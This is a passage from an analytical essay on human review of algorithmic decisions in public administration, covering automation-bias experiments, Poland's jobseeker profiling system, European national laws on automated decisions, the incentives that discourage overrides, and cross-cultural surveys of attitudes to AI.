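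In the 2021 study of clinicians, 220 participants chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Some saw recommendations from a machine-learning system, with various kinds of explanation. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate. Other research that the EDPS cites found that simple explanations can make people rely less on a system when the task is hard and they have a reason to be careful. So the assumption is false as a general rule, but some explanations do help. It probably matters whether the explanation makes a mistake easier to see. "High risk because of irregular income" sounds sensible and could mislead the benefits officer, but the officer can check a reason such as "two payments from the same employer on the same day".

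These problems have partial remedies. The EDPS cites research in which people showed less automation bias after seeing the system fail during training. It also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, as some radiologists do. An officer who had already written "late wages, probably honest" would have to change their mind to confirm the flag, rather than just click on it.

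### Who took part, and under what conditions

Green and Chen warn that their participants weren't judges and that judges might behave differently. The studies of radiologists and hiring professionals make it harder to blame poor results only on a lack of expertise. But the professionals in the JRC experiment used six facts about each stranger to predict how well that person would add numbers or repay a loan in a game. They couldn't phone a referee or ask about a gap in a CV. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said they were better than AI at assessing a person's particular situation and "soft" qualities. The experiment gave them almost no chance to show this, so its results apply better to the benefits officer with four minutes per file than to an officer who has time to investigate.

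Interviews can also give inaccurate results. Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relation between how much professionals said they had relied on the model and how often they followed it. A manager who asks officers whether they really check the flags may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

The stakes were also low. A participant in the pretrial experiment could lose at most eight cents on a bad prediction, and the predictions didn't send anyone to jail. Higher stakes might make reviewers more careful, or might lead them to choose whichever decision is easiest to defend. Evidence from real courts suggests that judges don't simply follow algorithmic recommendations. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment, which recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 per cent of defendants. According to research that Green and Chen cite, the share who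 got such a release rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, and then fell back towards its earlier level. This is strong evidence that judges didn't automatically agree with the assessment, but it doesn't show that they were right to disagree.

Most participants also spent little time with the system. Half of those in the pretrial experiment finished within 12 minutes, and the JRC's professionals made only 12 choices. Carelessness that develops over months of correct outputs can't appear in such a short session, so these experiments may underestimate it. They may also underestimate what reviewers learn from seeing how their decisions turn out. The JRC's professionals got no such feedback, and some complained about the lack of it. Reliance can also fall with experience. Green and Chen note that judges in Kentucky and Virginia relied less on risk assessments over time.

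The experiments also used older technology. The pretrial and JRC models produced numbers or grades from four to six facts, and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled date from 2020 to mid-2023. A newer system can write a fluent assessment of a whole file, which could help a reviewer find the important document or make a wrong conclusion more convincing. Experiments that gave reviewers a number or grade can't show which effect would be larger.

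*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked student tests graded by OpenAI's o4-mini language model. They had 20 minutes to check its marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases, and they wanted to know exactly what their job was. The workshops didn't measure how many errors people caught, but they suggest that reviewers who want to do the job properly may still fail because the task is too large.

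The professionals in the JRC study ignored good advice more than they followed bad advice, so automation bias can't fully explain their errors. The workshops also indicated that motivated experts can fail when their jobs are poorly designed. Both recent findings are consistent with the earlier one that people have trouble telling when a model is wrong.

Researchers still know much less about reviewers in their actual jobs than in experiments. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, notes a lack of empirical understanding of how human involvement works in practice. An office could reduce this gap by randomly assigning low-risk cases either to be decided by the model alone or to be reviewed by an officer, then investigating a sample from each group. When a decision could leave someone unable to pay rent, officers could review every case, and the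 office could use a full investigation to compare their decisions with the model's recommendations.

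## How institutions change what a reviewer can do

Participants in the experiments could reject a model's advice without explaining themselves to a supervisor or falling behind on the next case, but officials rarely can. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public make policy as well as carry it out. The rules leave them choices, and they have more cases than they can handle properly, so they develop routines for getting through the work, and these routines become the policy in practice for the people who depend on them.

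For such officials, a duty to review an algorithm's output is one more task to fit into their routines. How they carry it out depends on how much discretion the law leaves them, how hard or risky it is for them to disagree with the system, how managers organise their work, and who can examine the decision afterwards.

### Where the law leaves discretion

German law uses discretion to determine which decisions need a person. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An official has discretion if, for example, the law says the office "may" waive a repayment. An official has a margin of judgement if the law uses a vague term, such as "suitable", and the courts accept the official's view of what it covers.

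Finland added stricter conditions in 2023. Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025) explain in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* that authorities may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual consideration or an official has already given it that consideration. People must also have written the rules that the program follows. A program that learned from past cases can't decide alone, though it may assist an official. The German provision doesn't exclude such programs.

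In Finland, the benefits office's fraud model could therefore only assist the officer. The model learned from past cases, and deciding whether a claimant with an odd income tried to deceive the state requires individual consideration. A simple program could still refuse people whose savings exceed a fixed limit, leaving the officer with fewer routine files. But the office could then employ fewer officers and still give each of them only four minutes per file.

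It can also be hard to tell whether a decision involves discretion. Mäntylä and colleagues report that Finnish authorities still have some discretion over which cases count as routine "mass administration", and that whoever writes the program's rules makes subjective choices. Even a rule about monthly income, which looks mechanical, requires somebody to decide whether late wages belong to the month the claimant earned them or the month they arrived. Once a designer has settled this in the software, no official considers it again.

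An official without discretion can still catch a program's mistakes. Under the German and Finnish rules, no official does this in a fully automated case, so the claimant has to find any mistakes alone.

### Finland, Hungary and Sweden

Hungary permits automatic decisions under conditions similar to Finland's. The authority must already have all the data, the decision must not require discretion, and no other party may have an opposing interest. The authority must issue an automatic decision within 24 hours, whereas the full procedure can take 60 days.

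Mäntylä and colleagues chose Finland and Hungary because their legal histories differ. Finland belongs to the Nordic tradition, in which officials are used to strict legality and openness, while Hungary was under Soviet influence after the Second World War. Both countries nevertheless have detailed safeguards for automation. The researchers conclude that legal culture still matters, but that Europeanisation, the process by which EU law makes national laws more alike, plays a greater role than historical divisions.

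Nordic culture and EU law help explain why Finland and Sweden are similar, but not why Finland is stricter about automated decisions. Sweden shares Finland's legal tradition and is bound by the same EU law, yet its Administrative Procedure Act has supported automated decisions since 2018 without any specific provision limiting them.

Finland's constitution makes each civil servant individually liable for what they do in office, so Finnish lawyers had to ask who would be liable when a program decided. In Denmark, the state can fine a public authority for breaching data-protection law, which makes it less urgent to find a responsible individual. Mäntylä and colleagues suggest this may be why other Nordic countries have paid less attention to liability.

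The comparison concerns legal texts, so it doesn't show whether a Hungarian official who reviews an algorithm's output has more or less agency in practice than a Finnish one.

### How discretion moves to the designers

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers move discretion from the officials who meet the public to the programmers, statisticians and analysts who turn laws into software. They called this second group "system-level bureaucrats". When a programmer interprets a rule in software, the interpretation applies to every claimant instead of just one, much as a legislator's would.

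Bovens and Zouridis also noted that some laws are easier to program than others. A conditional law has the form "if savings exceed this amount, refuse the claim". A goal-oriented law lists interests for the official to weigh but does not specify how important each one is. To automate a goal-oriented law, somebody has to choose the weights.

The Polish system for sorting jobseekers, which ran from 2014 to 2019, automated a goal-oriented law. The statute required help "appropriate" to each person's needs, and a ministerial regulation listed fifteen factors without weighting them. The software replaced these factors with 24 multiple-choice questions and gave each answer between zero and eight points. One question was about what jobseekers would do to improve their chances of finding work. The scoring treated willingness to work without a contract as a good sign, although Polish labour law requires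 a written contract. A clerk could record the answer but couldn't change its score.

The system's designers also adjusted the formula so that about 60 per cent of jobseekers would fall into profile II, which gave access to the widest range of help, and 20 per cent into each of the other two profiles. The labour ministry later changed the targets to 70 per cent for profile II and 15 per cent for each of the others. It estimated that this would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people, but told neither parliament nor the public. The profiles therefore depended on how the ministry wanted to distribute scarce money as well as on what each jobseeker needed.

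This supports Bovens and Zouridis's claim that discretion moves away from front-line staff, but in Poland it didn't go mainly to technicians. Ministry officials and selected staff from employment offices wrote the questions and chose the initial scores. They began work in June 2012, almost two years before parliament passed the statute, so at first they had no law to translate. A statistician joined later, with the narrower job of improving the questionnaire and making the formula produce the proportions the ministry wanted.

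Who can correct a decision depends on who receives the discretion. If programmers had misread the statute, a lawyer could have corrected the error. A ministry that sets the proportions itself has no reason to treat them as a mistake, so the check has to come from parliament, the courts or the public. A clerk who overrides a profile helps that jobseeker but does not change the target.

Finland's law deals with this shift by making the people behind the software answerable. The immigration service had proposed making only the manager of the service liable for automated decisions. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee rejected this as formal and artificial, according to Mäntylä and colleagues. The parliamentary ombudsman objected to a similar arrangement at the tax administration, under which only the "process owners" were liable.

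Under the 2023 legislation, an authority must test its program, monitor the quality of the program's decisions, document the program's rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful, and record who is responsible for each of these tasks. Employees who do this work but are not civil servants have the same criminal liability as civil servants.

A named tester could still be blamed for a manager's decision, as the operators were at Three Mile Island. The record of tasks offers some protection, because a tester can point out that someone else chose the rule. But Mäntylä and colleagues find that the legislation leaves authorities considerable freedom in dividing responsibility, so an authority could assign it to people with little power to change the system.

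### What it costs to disagree

Polish clerks had the final say over each jobseeker's profile, but they seldom used it. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they overrode the system in just under 1 per cent of cases. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, in *Time to Question if We Should*, report that clerks accepted 99.4 per cent of profiles and changed the other 0.6 per cent. That figure comes from a 2015 report by the digital-rights group Panoptykon (2016), which used statistics from 100 labour offices as well as interviews. The highest figure, below 4 per cent, comes from Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*. The figures may differ because they cover different periods or offices.

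The clerks often agreed with the system, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that they were critical of it and still reluctant to override it. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

According to AlgorithmWatch, the figures were low mainly because clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The software made both problems worse because it prompted clerks to justify changing a profile but not accepting one.

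A one-sided rule of this kind can make it sensible for officers to confirm a flag they believe is wrong. Suppose the benefits officer reads a file and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance the flag is wrong. A supervisor checks every reversal, but learns of a wrong confirmation only if the claimant complains, and one in 20 claimants does.

| The officer's choice | Chance that it is wrong | Chance that the supervisor finds out if it is wrong | Risk of a reprimand |
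|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flag | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Reverse the flag | 40% | 100% | 40% |

The officer would be right more often by reversing the flag but is much safer confirming it. If the supervisor instead checked a random half of all decisions, and complaints played no part, the risk would be 30 per cent for confirming and 20 per cent for reversing. The officer would then be safer making the decision that is more likely to be right.

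The time needed to justify a reversal also discourages the officer from making one. If the officer reverses 15 flags in a day and must spend eight minutes justifying each reversal, the justifications take two hours, which is enough time to review 30 other files.

Requiring reasons for an override can be reasonable. The hiring and lending professionals in the JRC experiment often seem to have overridden a model to choose the kind of applicant they preferred, and some might have hesitated if required to write down why. The problem is that the requirement applies only when a reviewer disagrees with the model. An office could also ask for a sentence of explanation on a random sample of confirmations.

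Some Polish clerks found an easier way to disagree with the system than changing the profile it assigned. They entered answers that would produce the profile they wanted. These cases counted as agreement, so the override rate understated how much the clerks influenced the results. Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) found a related practice in a Danish job centre, where caseworkers used their own informal categories to make jobseekers fit the official ones.

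These workarounds preserve some agency but are a poor substitute for an override. The clerk has to guess how the system scores each answer, and Poland's labour ministry kept the scoring secret until Panoptykon obtained it. The jobseeker ends up with a false answer on file. The ministry has a record of the clerk agreeing with the system, so it doesn't learn what is wrong with it.

The 2022 opinions of China's Supreme People's Court on AI in the judiciary state that a system's output is for reference only, that judges make every ruling and bear responsibility for it, and that users may decline the system's help. But the opinions also allow courts to refer to the output when supervising judges. A judge who departs from a recommendation may therefore have to consider what a supervisor will think.

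A few months before the opinions appeared, the South China Morning Post reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* (2022) that judges who rejected the system's recommendation had to explain why in writing for the record. Judges usually give reasons for their rulings anyway, so the extra work might be small, but a separate record of disagreements would make them easy to count. A single newspaper report can't establish that courts across China enforce this requirement, and the requirement is hard to reconcile with the later right to decline the system's help. The report also doesn't show how often judges disagree or whether anyone has suffered for it, and it is much weaker evidence than the Polish finding that staff feared disagreeing.

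### How managers organise the work

Research on why people accept wrong outputs has focused on the reviewer's psychology. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that this research has neglected the reviewer's surroundings. She used several methods to study the same Polish system and identified four kinds of factors that shape how frontline staff oversee an algorithm: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

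The earlier Polish study, based on interviews, documents and statistics, gives examples of such factors. At the policy level, the rules were ambiguous and the software made it possible to monitor staff. According to AlgorithmWatch, the rules were ambiguous because the ministry presented the tool as advice that clerks could reject, but also wanted offices to decide more uniformly. A clerk who justified an override on the grounds that the tool was advisory would have been acting against the ministry's aim of uniformity.

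At the level of the organisation, working conditions and local managers both mattered. Managers passed the ministry's policy on to staff in their own way. Polish employment offices belong to local government, so the ministry couldn't simply order them to use the profiles as it wished. Managers could encourage clerks to use their judgement, but some forbade them to change a profile.

AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer in effect made the final decision, while in others its output was only one part of a broader assessment. Sometimes staff adjusted the decision to match what the jobseeker expected. The offices, in almost 350 towns and cities, all worked under the same statute and used the same software, so neither can account for these differences.

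Both Polish studies cover only one country and one fairly simple program. They can show that organisation matters there, but not how much it matters compared with workload or technology, or whether the four kinds of factor are equally important elsewhere. A hospital where doctors have strong professional bodies might be quite different, because a doctor who disagrees with a system can appeal to standards that the manager didn't write.

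Automation can also change the organisation. According to AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare in Europe, new systems often arrive alongside changes in caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities. A benefits office might, for example, introduce a fraud model and reassign half its officers in the same month. If the remaining officers then start approving every flag, comparing the months before and after can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of having fewer colleagues.

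### Who can examine the decision afterwards

An officer who expects someone to examine a decision has a reason to make it carefully, and the office has a reason to give the officer time to do so. Countries differ in what they let a court or an affected person examine. The AutAD project put the same questionnaire and hypothetical cases to experts in several legal systems. Ferrari Zumbini compares the results in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* and finds a common core of requirements that includes access to information, participation, human supervision and the ability to contest a decision.

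The agreement is weaker on details. Suppose a claimant wants to know how a program reached a decision about them. Ferrari Zumbini describes these duties of disclosure:

| Legal system | What the authority has to disclose |
|---|---|
| France | That it used an algorithm, and on request the rules and the source code |
| Italy | How the software works, including the source code |
| Spain | A published description of the mechanism, data and logic, and since 2025 the source code |
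| Netherlands | The relevant data and assumptions, including the claimant's own data as the program used them |
| United Kingdom | The factual and legal grounds for the decision |

The Spanish duty to disclose source code comes from a dispute over BOSCO, a program that determines who is eligible for a welfare subsidy called the social bonus. Civio, a non-profit, asked for the source code, and in September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court recognised Civio's right to have it.

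Access to source code helps an organisation with programmers more than it helps a claimant. The claimant who received two months' wages at once would learn more under the Dutch rule, because the data would show a doubled income for one month. Civio needs the code to find out whether a program applies the law correctly to everyone. Ferrari Zumbini argues that access to documents isn't enough and that authorities have to make their systems intelligible. She also warns that legal rights can differ from practice, and gives China's data protection law as an example.

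Countries also differ on who may correct an automated decision. In Hungary, a person who receives an automatic decision that cannot be appealed has five days to ask the same authority to re-examine the application in a full procedure. Mäntylä and colleagues write that offering only this would be unconstitutional in Finland. A Finnish authority may also re-examine its decision first, generally without automation, but the person can typically then go to a court or another independent body.

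The Hungarian remedy may be faster, and a full procedure can correct a factual mistake. The remedy is less suitable for a claimant who disputes the authority's reading of the law, because the authority would be judging its own interpretation. An official there may also hesitate to reverse a result if managers regard each reversal as a failure.

Polish jobseekers had even less recourse. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), they couldn't appeal against their profile, although about a third of them were placed in a group formally excluded from most employment programmes. AlgorithmWatch notes that many complained under general administrative law anyway. Because there was no proper appeal, clerks risked little by confirming a wrong profile.

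An appeal might not have changed this. The cautious benefits officer in the example is safer confirming a doubtful flag than reversing it unless about two-thirds of wrongly flagged claimants complain, and few offices will see a complaint rate that high. A right to review increases the officer's agency more if supervisors also stop being more suspicious of reversals than of confirmations.

A review of the whole system ended profiling in Poland. The country's Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the constitutional court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have determined which data the tool could use. The government then abolished profiling. The Commissioner won on a procedural point, and the court didn't require that clerks have more time or freedom to disagree with the tool. But the ruling led to the removal of a system that clerks had disliked for years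 and hardly ever overruled.

### Resources and technology as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation may be that reviewers have more agency wherever offices have enough staff and good software, and that legal and organisational differences are secondary.

Mäntylä and colleagues report that practical obstacles long slowed legislation on automated decisions in Slovakia, Croatia and Romania. Drawing on research from Slovakia, they explain that authorities can't automate a decision if the information exists only in conversations or free text, or if their databases are incomplete. Hungarian law allows automatic decisions, but officials still handle most cases in a short procedure because the technical conditions for automation are often missing. Hungarian applicants may therefore get human decisions because a database is inadequate, and automated ones once it improves.

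Money was also very short in Poland, where fewer than 13 in 100 registered jobseekers received a place on an employment programme in 2011. Even a clerk with complete freedom to decide would have had to turn most people away.

But resources and technology can't fully explain why countries regulate automated decisions differently. Finland and Sweden both have highly digitised administrations, yet their rules are very different. Ferrari Zumbini concludes that these differences depend on political and regulatory choices as well as technological maturity, and points out that the United States moved from a more rights-oriented framework in 2024 to a more deregulatory one in 2025. American agencies' technology and budgets can't have changed enough in a year to explain that shift. However, these examples concern the rules, and a country can change its rules without changing what reviewers do.

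The differences among Polish employment offices are more relevant here, because they concern what staff did. Every office used the same program, so technology can't explain the differences, but staffing might. If clerks in the offices that treated the profile as final each had twice as many jobseekers as clerks elsewhere, workload could be the whole explanation, and the evidence so far doesn't rule this out. Workload less easily explains the fear of repercussions, because a clerk with plenty of time can still be afraid of a supervisor.

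It is more useful to separate the rules about disagreeing with an algorithm from the time reviewers have to do so than to call both institutional, because an office can change one without the other. Parliament decides how many clerks to pay for, but if that made staffing institutional, no finding could count against the institutional explanation.

An employment service with several hundred offices could run an experiment by randomly dividing them into four equal groups. One group would get more time per case, one would no longer have to justify overrides, one would get both changes and one would get neither. The service could then compare how many wrong outputs staff caught and how many correct ones they reversed. If staff caught 20 per cent of wrong outputs with neither change, 25 per cent with either change alone and 60 per cent with both, most of the improvement would come from the combination,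 and it would make little sense to ask whether resources or institutions had caused it.

Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight make such a result plausible. A clerk with more time can discover that a profile is wrong but may still be afraid to change it. Without enough time, even a clerk who has nothing to fear may miss the mistake. If the result holds, a government that copies only another country's override rule, or only its staffing levels, should expect a small part of the benefit.

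## How culture bears on the meaning of agency

Two countries could have the same staffing levels and override rules and still get different results from their reviewers. An officer in one country may see overriding the system as standing by their own judgement, while an officer in the other may see it as breaking with the colleagues who chose the system. If both are right about what acting well means where they live, a law that requires "meaningful" human involvement might require different things of them.

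### Two models of agency

In psychology, this idea goes back largely to Markus and Kitayama's *Culture and the Self* (1991). They argued that people in different cultures have strikingly different ideas of the self, of other people and of how the two depend on each other. These ideas can influence, and in their view often determine, how people think, what they feel and what motivates them.

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies two existing cultural models of agency to technology and treats them as two among several. In the independent model, a person is separate from other people and from their surroundings. Actions come from the person's own goals, desires and feelings, and people show who they are by changing the world to suit these. In the interdependent model, a person is connected to others and to their surroundings from the start. People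 act in response to what a situation requires, so they have to work out what others think and adjust to it.

The interdependent model describes a different form of agency, not a lesser one. In *What Drives Whom?*, Hernandez and Iyengar propose that people from cultures that stress independence are more "personally agentic", and those from cultures that stress interdependence are more "collectively agentic". For example, Americans' decisions about leaving a job depend more on how well the job fits them, while Indians' depend more on their connections with others in the organisation (Markus, 2016). Both groups are making decisions for reasons. Research comparing the two countries also suggests that Americans find acting autonomously more satisfying than meeting social expectations, while Indians find both highly satisfying.

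Suppose two benefits officers reverse the flag on the claimant who received two months' wages at once. One thinks the model is wrong and trusts their own reading of the payslip. The other thinks an official owes every claimant a proper look at the payslip, and asks a colleague before reversing the flag. The claimant gets the same result for the same factual reason, but the officers would describe what they did quite differently.

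### From the self to the law

The argument that culture changes what human involvement means has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What counts as acting as an agent depends on a model of the self.
2. These models differ between cultures.
3. Legal tests of human involvement presuppose the independent model.
4. So the tests mean different things in different places.

The first premise could mean that people's model of the self affects when they feel like agents and what they admire in an agent. Markus and Kitayama's work supports this reading, because it concerns thought, emotion and motivation. The premise could also mean that whether someone *is* an agent depends on the model, which is a much stronger claim and the one the argument requires. People in two countries may disagree about whether a good patient questions the doctor and still agree about whether a particular patient has understood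 the diagnosis.

A reason can be someone's own because they accept it, wherever they got it from. This answers an objection that a defender of the argument could raise, that the definition of agency is biased because it requires a person to act "for reasons of their own". Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility excludes a brainwashed person, but there is no obvious ground for excluding someone who grew up valuing duty. The officer who checks the payslip because officials owe this to claimants has a reason of their own, and that reason bears on the claim.

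The third premise mostly does not hold for the tests for reviewers. The European guidelines and Colorado's law cover a reviewer's authority, competence and use of the evidence, not whether the reviewer acts from personal conviction or a sense of duty. Reviewers also do not always have to work alone, since the Dutch draft guidance allows for teams and the AI Act generally requires two people for biometric matches.

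Wagner's criterion of regular disagreement comes closest to presupposing the independent model, because it measures agency by how regularly a person departs from the machine. An officer who dislikes open disagreement might instead ask the model's designers to correct a faulty flag before anyone acts on it. This would help the claimant, and perhaps many others, but it wouldn't be recorded as an override. This is another reason not to require disagreement.

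The premise is more plausible for the rights of affected people. Under Article 22, one person objects to one decision on their own behalf. Someone who thinks a public complaint would shame their family may never object, so the same right would protect them less. But this is a difference in how people use the right, and legislators can respond to it, as South Korea's did by allowing representatives and collective mediation.

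South Korea and China also fit the argument poorly. Psychologists usually say the interdependent model is common in both countries, yet both have given individuals a right to refuse automated decisions. If this right made sense only to people with an independent model, legislators there would have had little reason to adopt it. This evidence isn't strong, because legislators borrow from foreign statutes and, according to Wang, the Chinese right has had little practical effect on the state.

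### What three groups wanted from AI

Ge and colleagues, who include Markus, provide the most direct evidence on the second premise and its connection with AI. In a pilot study, 373 people chose one of seven pictures to show how a person and their environment should ideally influence each other. A score of 1 meant that the environment strongly influences the person, and 7 meant the reverse. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. As predicted, the Chinese average was lower than that of each American group, and both differences were statistically significant. But all three averages were within half a point of the scale's midpoint, so on average each group wanted influence to run both ways.

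In the main study, each respondent read about one of six imagined future systems and answered questions about their ideal AI. They rated the importance of control and connection from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important). They also chose between pairs of descriptions, such as an AI with autonomy and one with little autonomy.

| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
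| Respondents | 127 | 105 | 116 |
| Importance of people having control over the AI | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of people having a sense of connection with the AI | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Preferred an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Preferred an AI that interacts with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Chinese respondents rated control 0.49 points lower than European Americans did, and connection 1.20 points higher. Cultural group accounted for about 5 per cent of the variance in control ratings and 17 per cent in connection ratings, and the rest was among people within the same group. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would rate control higher than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups were the same.

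The overall average for control was 4.01 out of 5. Chinese respondents rated control almost as highly as connection, so they wanted connection as well as control. The ratings suggest that the groups differed somewhat in how much they valued control and considerably more in what else they wanted.

The choices in the last two rows of the table are better evidence for a deep difference. Three-quarters of the Chinese respondents wanted an AI with autonomy, and about half wanted it to set the terms of its dealings with people. But respondents had to pick one of two options, and they were imagining an *ideal* AI. Someone might want an ideal AI to have autonomy and still want an officer to check the system that a benefits office actually uses.

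The six imagined systems managed a home, a person's well-being, a team, someone's learning, wildlife conservation and a factory. None made an official decision about a person. The question about control also referred to "people" in general, so respondents may have thought of users, operators or society. Their answers don't show how much control they would want as claimants, or expect an officer to exercise.

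It is also hard to know whether culture explains the differences. Ge and colleagues measured models of the self in a pilot study and preferences about AI in the main study, using separately recruited samples. They infer the connection from group differences on both measures, so they can't show that the more interdependent people within a group cared less about control.

The Chinese participants were younger and more often male, and they reported higher positions on their country's income scale. When Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, the difference in control fell only slightly, to 0.44, so these factors explain little of it. They acknowledge that other factors might explain it, such as tolerance of ambiguity or fear of losing a job to AI. The groups also answered in different languages, and "control" and its Chinese translation may not have quite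 the same associations.

Comparing the African American and European American respondents partly separates country from culture, because both groups live under the same federal government. The African Americans rated connection about half a point higher. Different national laws can't explain that, although different experiences of the same institutions might. On control, the two American groups didn't differ significantly, and both differed from the Chinese respondents. National institutions could therefore more easily explain the difference in control, which is smaller than the difference in connection but matters more for human oversight.

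### Fear and preference in more countries

If the two models explained people's attitudes to automated decisions, those attitudes should vary roughly with how individualistic a country is. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each country. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they feared AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist.

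Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. Under the two models, one would expect India and the United States to be at opposite ends. Dong and colleagues also compared fear with Hofstede's scores, which rate whole countries on dimensions such as individualism, and with measures including wealth, religiosity and the rule of law. They found no significant correlation for any of the six occupations. But with only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

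The countries differed by more than chance. Dong and colleagues compared the real countries with 20 imaginary ones, which they created by drawing answers at random from the whole sample. For the six occupations, the variance between countries ranged from 13.2 to 37.1 for the real countries and from 1.0 to 4.2 for the imaginary ones. The differences between the real countries were still small, with a standard deviation of about four to six points on the 100-point scale.

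Dong and colleagues offered another explanation for these differences. Participants also rated how far each occupation requires eight traits, such as fairness and warmth, and how far AI could ever have them. The more of the required traits people thought AI could match, the less they feared it. This relationship accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in average fear across countries and occupations, but less than 1 per cent of the variation between individuals. A country's people may therefore fear AI in a job because they expect more of whoever does it, even if they have the same idea of agency as people elsewhere.

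Of the six occupations in the survey, judges are the most like an official who decides a claim. People in all 20 countries feared AI judges most or second-most. They feared them substantially more than the trait-based explanation predicted, so something besides a lack of fairness or warmth seems to bother people about AI judges. People may fear that nobody would answer for the ruling, but the survey didn't test that.

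Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries to choose between a human and an algorithm in ten situations, most involving serious risks. In every country, a strong majority preferred the human. Telling participants about the person's expertise raised the majority by only about three percentage points, which suggests that expertise wasn't the main reason for the preference.

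General attitudes to AI vary more. *WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025), a think-tank report, examines a 2023 survey of 31 countries in which people in developed Western economies viewed AI significantly less positively than people in emerging and non-Western ones. The title refers to people who are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and whose psychology may be unusual. Howell considers whether this psychology explains the difference, but also suggests that people living under weak institutions may prefer a precise algorithm to inconsistent or corrupt officials.

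The second explanation depends on how people expect their local officials to use their power, not on different models of the self. A claimant who expects the officer to want a bribe may prefer a program, while one who trusts the officer prefers a person. Both could have the same idea of what it means for someone to decide a case.

These surveys also measure attitudes. They didn't test whether respondents would reverse a flag while a supervisor watched, and an officer who says human control is extremely important may still confirm every flag. The hiring and lending professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment couldn't accurately report even their own reliance on a model.

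The division into independent and interdependent cultures is rough. In *Is the Western Conception of the Self "Peculiar"*, a response to Markus and Kitayama's article, Spiro warned against assuming that people think of themselves the way their culture's official or religious ideas describe the person. Kitayama and Salvador now distinguish Arab, East Asian, Latin American and South Asian zones, among others, and describe psychological diversity that the older contrast between East and West leaves out. A law designed for "interdependent cultures" as a group would therefore have to work in places that may have little in common except that they aren't Western.

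### Why Europe and the United States disagreed

Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, traces differences between European and American data protection and privacy law to the cultural contexts in which the laws emerged. European law gave people a right to a human in the loop to protect their dignity, while American law encouraged full automation to establish and celebrate the fairness and objectivity of computers.

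Europe's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which preceded the GDPR, already contained a similar right for processing that evaluated things such as people's creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Jones judged in an earlier article, *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015), that exceptions had significantly weakened the directive's right. She also objected that if some people can leave a system that processes everyone else, the benefits may go to those who have historically received them. This is close to Huq's worry about who appeals, and shows why somemight consider full automation more respectful.

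The two models of agency can't easily explain this disagreement, because psychologists usually count both Western Europe and the United States as independent. Kitayama, Park and colleagues (2009) do expect substantial differences in mentality between them, partly because of Americans' history of settling a frontier. But Jones found that European law insists on a human in the loop more than American law does. We would expect the reverse if the frontier made Americans more independent and independence makes people want control.

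A better explanation may be that Europeans and Americans worry about different threats. The legal scholar James Whitman argues that Europeans see privacy as an aspect of dignity, threatened mainly by the media, while Americans see it as an aspect of freedom, threatened mainly by the government. *Gender Transition*, an article on the right to be forgotten, summarises his view but objects that it reduces dignity to honour and public image, when dignity is a person's potential for self-determination and doesn't depend on how others see them. If so, Whitman has found two traditions of protecting people but hasn't shown that dignity is a European value.

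American law is also less consistent than the contrast suggests, as Jones's own examples from 2015 show. In cases about searches, American courts have tended to treat collection by a machine as less intrusive than observation by a person, finding that the state invades someone's privacy only when information reaches a human being. In *United States v. Karo*, the Supreme Court held that a hidden tracking beacon didn't invade a man's privacy until agents monitored it.

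Legislators took the opposite view on automated phone calls. A political campaign can phone any number if a person dials it, but needs prior consent to make automated calls to mobile phones. States disagree about traffic cameras. Several allow camera enforcement without an officer present, whereas Nevada allows the equipment only if an officer is holding it or it is in a police vehicle or building.

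The differences between these rules make more sense if people want the same thing, such as freedom from intrusion, but disagree about whether a person or a machine threatens it more in a particular setting. A single national attitude to machines can't have produced all of the rules. Many people would rather have a program than a stranger scan their emails, but would rather have a person decide whether to fire them.

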